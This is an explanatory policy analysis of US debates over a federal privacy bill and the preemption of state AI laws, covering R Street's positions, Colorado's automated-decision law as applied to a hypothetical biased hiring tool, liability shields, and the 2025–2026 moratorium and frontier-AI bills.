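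According to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act* (2026), the bill's drafters reply that state laws do not generally let individuals sue either. *The SECURE Data Act* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, supports them and lists 20 state laws that leave enforcement to government. But it lists only 10 that give businesses a chance to fix violations first, as the bill does, so the bill is more lenient than many states on that point. Pugh wanted "balanced" enforcement but did not say whether that ruled out all private lawsuits. The 2024 bill included a compromise that let people sue for actual losses but not for fixed penalties.

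On discrimination, the bill bars companies from processing data in violation of federal civil rights law. This provision adds little to what is already illegal, and the Federal Trade Commission could not enforce it. Fitzgerald wanted stronger limits and noted that 19 of the 22 state privacy laws require companies to assess the risks of some data uses, while the bill does not. Someone who shares Pugh's view could answer that discrimination belongs in civil rights law, which applies with or without AI. The strength of that answer depends on how well existing law works against automated decisions.

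The hardest disagreement is over state protections. Twelve states require companies to honor a browser setting that opts a person out of data sales and targeted advertising on every site at once. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data. The bill would probably displace these rules and replace the browser requirement with a study. Fitzgerald called weak rules with broad preemption "worse than no federal data privacy law at all". But EPIC accepts preemption in some cases. It supported the 2024 bill and a similar 2022 bill, which the House committee had approved 53 to 2, because it thought their protections were mostly stronger than the states'.

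Supporters of the 2026 bill emphasize the people whom no state law protects. At the hearing, Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance argued that companies should use people's data responsibly and keep it secure "no matter where they live", according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The bill would give new rights to residents of the 28 states without a comprehensive privacy law, but residents of Maryland could lose some of theirs. Whether the country would be better off overall depends partly on how many more states would pass strong laws without the bill.

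Supporters also point to the cost of complying with many different state laws. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the subcommittee that small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements, according to IANS. Fitzgerald answered that Congress could set a strong minimum and let states go further, as it has done in laws on credit reporting and video rentals, without prompting many new state laws. Her comparison is weaker for general privacy law, where states have been very active. Another four comprehensive state laws take effect in 2027 and 2028, and five states have recently amended theirs, Quinlan reported. A strong federal minimum might slow state lawmaking, but only preemption would guarantee the single standard that Pugh wanted.

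## Existing law, state AI laws and R Street's wider position

Whether Congress should override state AI laws depends partly on what would protect people without them. Supporters of a light touch say existing law already covers most of the harm AI can do. Pugh made this argument only briefly, pointing to guidance and enforcement by federal agencies. His colleague Adam Thierer developed it in detail. Thierer also concluded that Congress should bar states for a period of years from adding AI-specific rules, a conclusion that does not appear in Pugh's four documents.

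Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, listed existing laws against unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights laws, the government's power to recall products, and the common law that courts apply to injuries. Most of these apply regardless of the technology involved. Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying there is “no AI exemption from the laws on the books” (Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*).

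The argument assumes that agencies will use these powers, but Thierer has not always wanted them to. In an October 2023 R Street commentary, *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, he warned that Khan's commission might “overzealously harass AI innovators”.

Old laws can also fit new technology badly. In October 2025 the R Street Institute told the White House that vehicle standards written for human drivers were keeping purpose-built robotaxis from being certified. Old laws that are supposed to protect people from AI can have the same problem. Discrimination law should adapt better than most, because it concerns how employers and lenders treat people rather than what equipment they use.

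### A biased hiring tool under existing law

Suppose a company in Denver buys software that scores job applicants. The vendor trained it on records of past hires, who were mostly men. The software recommends 60% of men for an interview but 30% of women, though nobody intended this.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers with at least 15 workers, and it can apply even when the employer did not intend to discriminate. A rejected woman would first have to show that the tool caused the gap, though she would not have to explain how the model works. Federal guidelines generally treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and here the women's rate is half. The company would then have to prove that the scores are related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, she could win by showing that a less discriminatory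 method would have worked as well and that the company refused to adopt it.

Existing law therefore covers this harm, as Thierer argued, but the applicant may have trouble finding out about it. She receives a rejection email, and Title VII does not require the company to tell her that software scored her or how other women fared. A government investigation could uncover the pattern, but in April 2025, the same month Thierer filed his comments, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects. Private parties could still sue, but only if someone suspected a problem.

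### What Colorado's AI law adds

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Thierer cited it as an example of state overreach. He objected to its paperwork, to open-ended terms such as "consequential decisions", and to what he considered a mistaken assumption that AI systems are inherently biased. Governor Jared Polis also had doubts, and when he signed the law he called on Congress to limit and preempt such state rules.

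Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Legislators delayed it, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The legislature then replaced it by large majorities, and Polis signed the new version on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

The old law would have made companies manage the risk of discrimination and assess the effects of their systems, Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* explains. The new one, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly makes them give people information. From January 1, 2027, it covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and essential public services. For the applicant in Denver, it would work like this:

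- The company must give clear notice that it uses such a tool, for example through a link near the job application.
- Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played. It must also tell her how to learn the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used.
- She can have false information corrected, such as a missing degree, but she cannot demand a different score.
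- She can ask a trained person with authority to overturn the decision to review it, to the extent this is “commercially reasonable”.

The law does not require anyone to test the tool for bias, and it does not change what she must prove in a discrimination case. It makes existing law easier to use by alerting her that there is something to investigate. But she will not learn from an explanation of one rejection that the tool recommends half as many women as men. She would probably still need a lawsuit or an official investigation to get those figures.

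Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. People can still sue for discrimination under older state laws. In those cases, the court divides fault between the employer and the vendor, and the vendor is responsible only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to.

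The revised law addresses some of R Street's complaints. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes, as Thierer had recommended. The law also exempts firewalls, anti-malware software and other cybersecurity technology, so it should not affect the anomaly detectors that Pugh wanted to protect.

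Colorado's law does not solve the problem of conflicting state rules. California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, found large differences between the two. If a recruiter considers a tool's score alongside other evidence and makes the final choice, Colorado's law can apply but California's rules probably do not. California also exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado has no size threshold. A national employer will have to work out which rules cover each of its tools.

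Businesses have little time to prepare, as Colorado was still holding hearings on draft rules in late October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general had promised to focus on “egregious and intentional violations”, but Crenshaw pointed out that this would not bind future enforcement. He also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs.

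### Liability shields and the remedies they limit

Lawsuits matter more if the government does not check products before release. But two proposals in Pugh and Wong's R Street Institute comments would limit some of these lawsuits. One would shield open-source developers, with the broadest protection for lower-risk models, and the other would create safe harbors for organizations that adopt privacy-enhancing technologies.

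There is a good case for protecting some open-source developers. Suppose a student releases a free AI writing tutor, and a stranger modifies it to produce scam emails. The student earns nothing from the model, cannot see who is using it and cannot recall the copies. A court might well decide that only the scammer was to blame, but the student could still spend a lot on lawyers before winning. Fear of that expense could discourage people from publishing useful models. Legal protection that decreases as a model's risk increases would still leave the makers of more dangerous models open to lawsuits.

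But the scammer may be abroad or have no money, so a shield could leave the victim with nobody to sue. Pugh and Wong also did not say who would decide which models count as lower-risk, and a harmless model can become more dangerous after others modify it. They did not make the shield depend on following the security checklist they proposed in the same filing. Adding that condition would give developers a reason to use the checklist, much as Ohio and Utah reward companies that follow recognized cybersecurity standards.

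The privacy safe harbor has a similar weakness. A hospital might add too little noise to patient records before sharing them, so that outsiders can identify patients. If good faith were enough to block lawsuits, the patients could not recover their losses even though the hospital had been careless. Congress could instead protect the hospital from fines and let patients sue for actual harm.

Colorado's law protects developers in another way. A vendor is not liable when a customer uses its tool in an unintended way, but the victim can still sue the customer. The R Street Institute later suggested a similar approach for self-driving commercial vehicles, making manufacturers responsible for design defects, operators for maintenance and owners for misuse.

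Pugh's other public remark on liability came in January 2025, when he said he would be surprised if the Trump administration embraced “new categories of liability” in cybersecurity (Vasquez, 2025, *Businesses prepare to update their cybersecurity playbooks for the Trump era*). He did not say whether he would have welcomed them.

### Thierer's case for a moratorium

Thierer begins his argument for a moratorium with the number of state AI bills. State legislators introduced more than 900 in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. A company that sells one model nationwide may find it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so a few large states could set policy for the whole country. Thierer thought large companies could cope with this better than startups.

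He would have preferred Congress to preempt such laws outright, but he doubted that its members could soon agree on a national framework. A moratorium would not require that agreement, and it would give small companies and open-source developers room to grow and officials time to learn which problems need new rules. Existing laws would continue to apply. Unlike most later proposals, Thierer's version could also have paused new federal rules.

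He cited two precedents. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing certain taxes on internet access and online commerce, and a 2004 law limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Both laws were much narrower than a ban on state AI rules, which could affect hiring, health care and elections. Counting bills also overstates the burden, since most never become law. And a pause is meant to allow time for learning, but it would prevent officials from comparing the results of different state rules.

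### From the House provision to the bills of December 2026

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a moratorium on state AI laws. States would have been barred for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The moratorium exempted criminal laws, laws that help companies deploy AI, and laws that treat AI like comparable technology.

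Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate budget bills must deal mainly with money, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding. His version also dropped the exception for criminal laws. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) warned that this could have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn shortened the moratorium to five years, but she then turned against it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, attributed the vote to bad drafting and procedure rather than near-unanimous opposition to the idea.

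President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On December 11, 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to try to withhold broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous", according to EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025). In March 2026, the White House released a framework for national legislation, which could not displace state laws unless Congress enacted it.

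In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a different compromise in the draft Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of leading developers twice a year and, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), preempted state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

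In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act. It included audits, incident reports and catastrophic-risk assessments, with requirements that varied by developer size. Its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

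By early December, the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also impose licensing by requiring approval before an advanced model is released. Congress had passed none of them.

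### Objections to preemption and R Street's replies

Opponents of the moratorium disagreed about whether Congress should ever limit state AI laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that states would have to stand aside “[e]ven if Congress does nothing on AI for the next ten years”, according to ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a “terrible idea”*. The EFF argued that Congress responds to new technology much more slowly than states do. This is mainly an objection to leaving a gap in regulation, but it also counts against permanent preemption, because federal rules could become outdated.

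EPIC wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, the same arrangement Fitzgerald later urged for privacy. Alvarez took a similar view but accepted that narrow preemption can be appropriate. At the very least, she wanted Congress to pair any limits on states with “meaningful and enforceable federal protections”.

Americans for Responsible Innovation was the most open to preemption. Writing for the group in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) said preemption was “not necessarily harmful” and could spare small companies the cost of following many different laws. He objected that the 2025 proposals would remove state protections without replacing them. He thought they would probably void an Illinois law that bans discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and requires employers to disclose when they use it. They might also void part of Texas's privacy law, which lets people opt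 out of some automated profiling. Pugh and Wong had recommended Texas as a model three months earlier.

Frazier and Thierer replied that AI would not go unregulated, because consumer protection, civil rights and product liability laws would remain in force. They expected general privacy laws to survive, but not provisions aimed only at AI. They also noted that Congress had removed state barriers to internet commerce in the 1990s without creating a new regulatory system. Their reply is fairly strong for the hiring tool, because a general law already prohibits the harm. It is weaker for a frontier model that could help someone build a weapon, because general laws mostly apply after the damage is done and seldom require developers to test for such dangers.

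Frazier and Thierer responded to the objection that states should be free to experiment by arguing that states could still pass technology-neutral laws. A state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its rules for all automated decision systems. But the House provision specifically covered automated decision systems, including those that use ordinary statistics. The moratorium might have blocked the state's rules unless they also applied to comparable systems outside that broad definition.

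After the Senate vote, Thierer offered Congress a more precise alternative to a moratorium in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025). Only the federal government would regulate frontier models. States could not require audits or impact assessments to prevent algorithmic bias, but they could punish harmful uses of AI under general laws. They would also keep control over AI in their own schools, police forces and elections. Thierer was open to “light-touch” federal rules on transparency or liability. This comes closer to what Haykel wanted, but Thierer did not make preemption conditional on Congress passing those rules.

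### How Pugh's position differs from Thierer's

Thierer feared that Biden's 2023 executive order would put developers in a "regulatory cage" and blamed dystopian science fiction for much of the demand for regulation. Pugh and Chang's commentary was more measured and focused on how agencies would carry out the order. Both commentaries still warned of overreach, and Thierer praised the order's plans to attract skilled immigrants.

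By 2025 they were closer in tone, and both opposed a patchwork of state laws. In the R Street Institute's March comments, Pugh and Wong wrote that AI-specific state and local laws were “only making things worse” for companies already dealing with about 20 state privacy laws. They proposed a national privacy law with strong preemption but did not call for a moratorium. Pugh was still at R Street when the House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, but he neither endorses nor opposes it in any of his four documents. His complaint about state AI laws suggests some sympathy with the moratorium's aim, but not necessarily support for a ten-year ban.

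Unlike a moratorium alone, Pugh's privacy law would give people federal rights in return for the state rights it displaced. But the difference may be smaller for state laws on automated decisions. Colorado's law applies only to technology that processes personal data, and one of the main rights it grants is to correct that data. If Congress preempted every state law that “relates to” a federal privacy act, as the SECURE Data Act would, a court might strike down parts of Colorado's law. The applicant in Denver would then keep a right to correct her data only if the federal act covered job applicants, and she could lose the explanation and human review that Colorado gives her.
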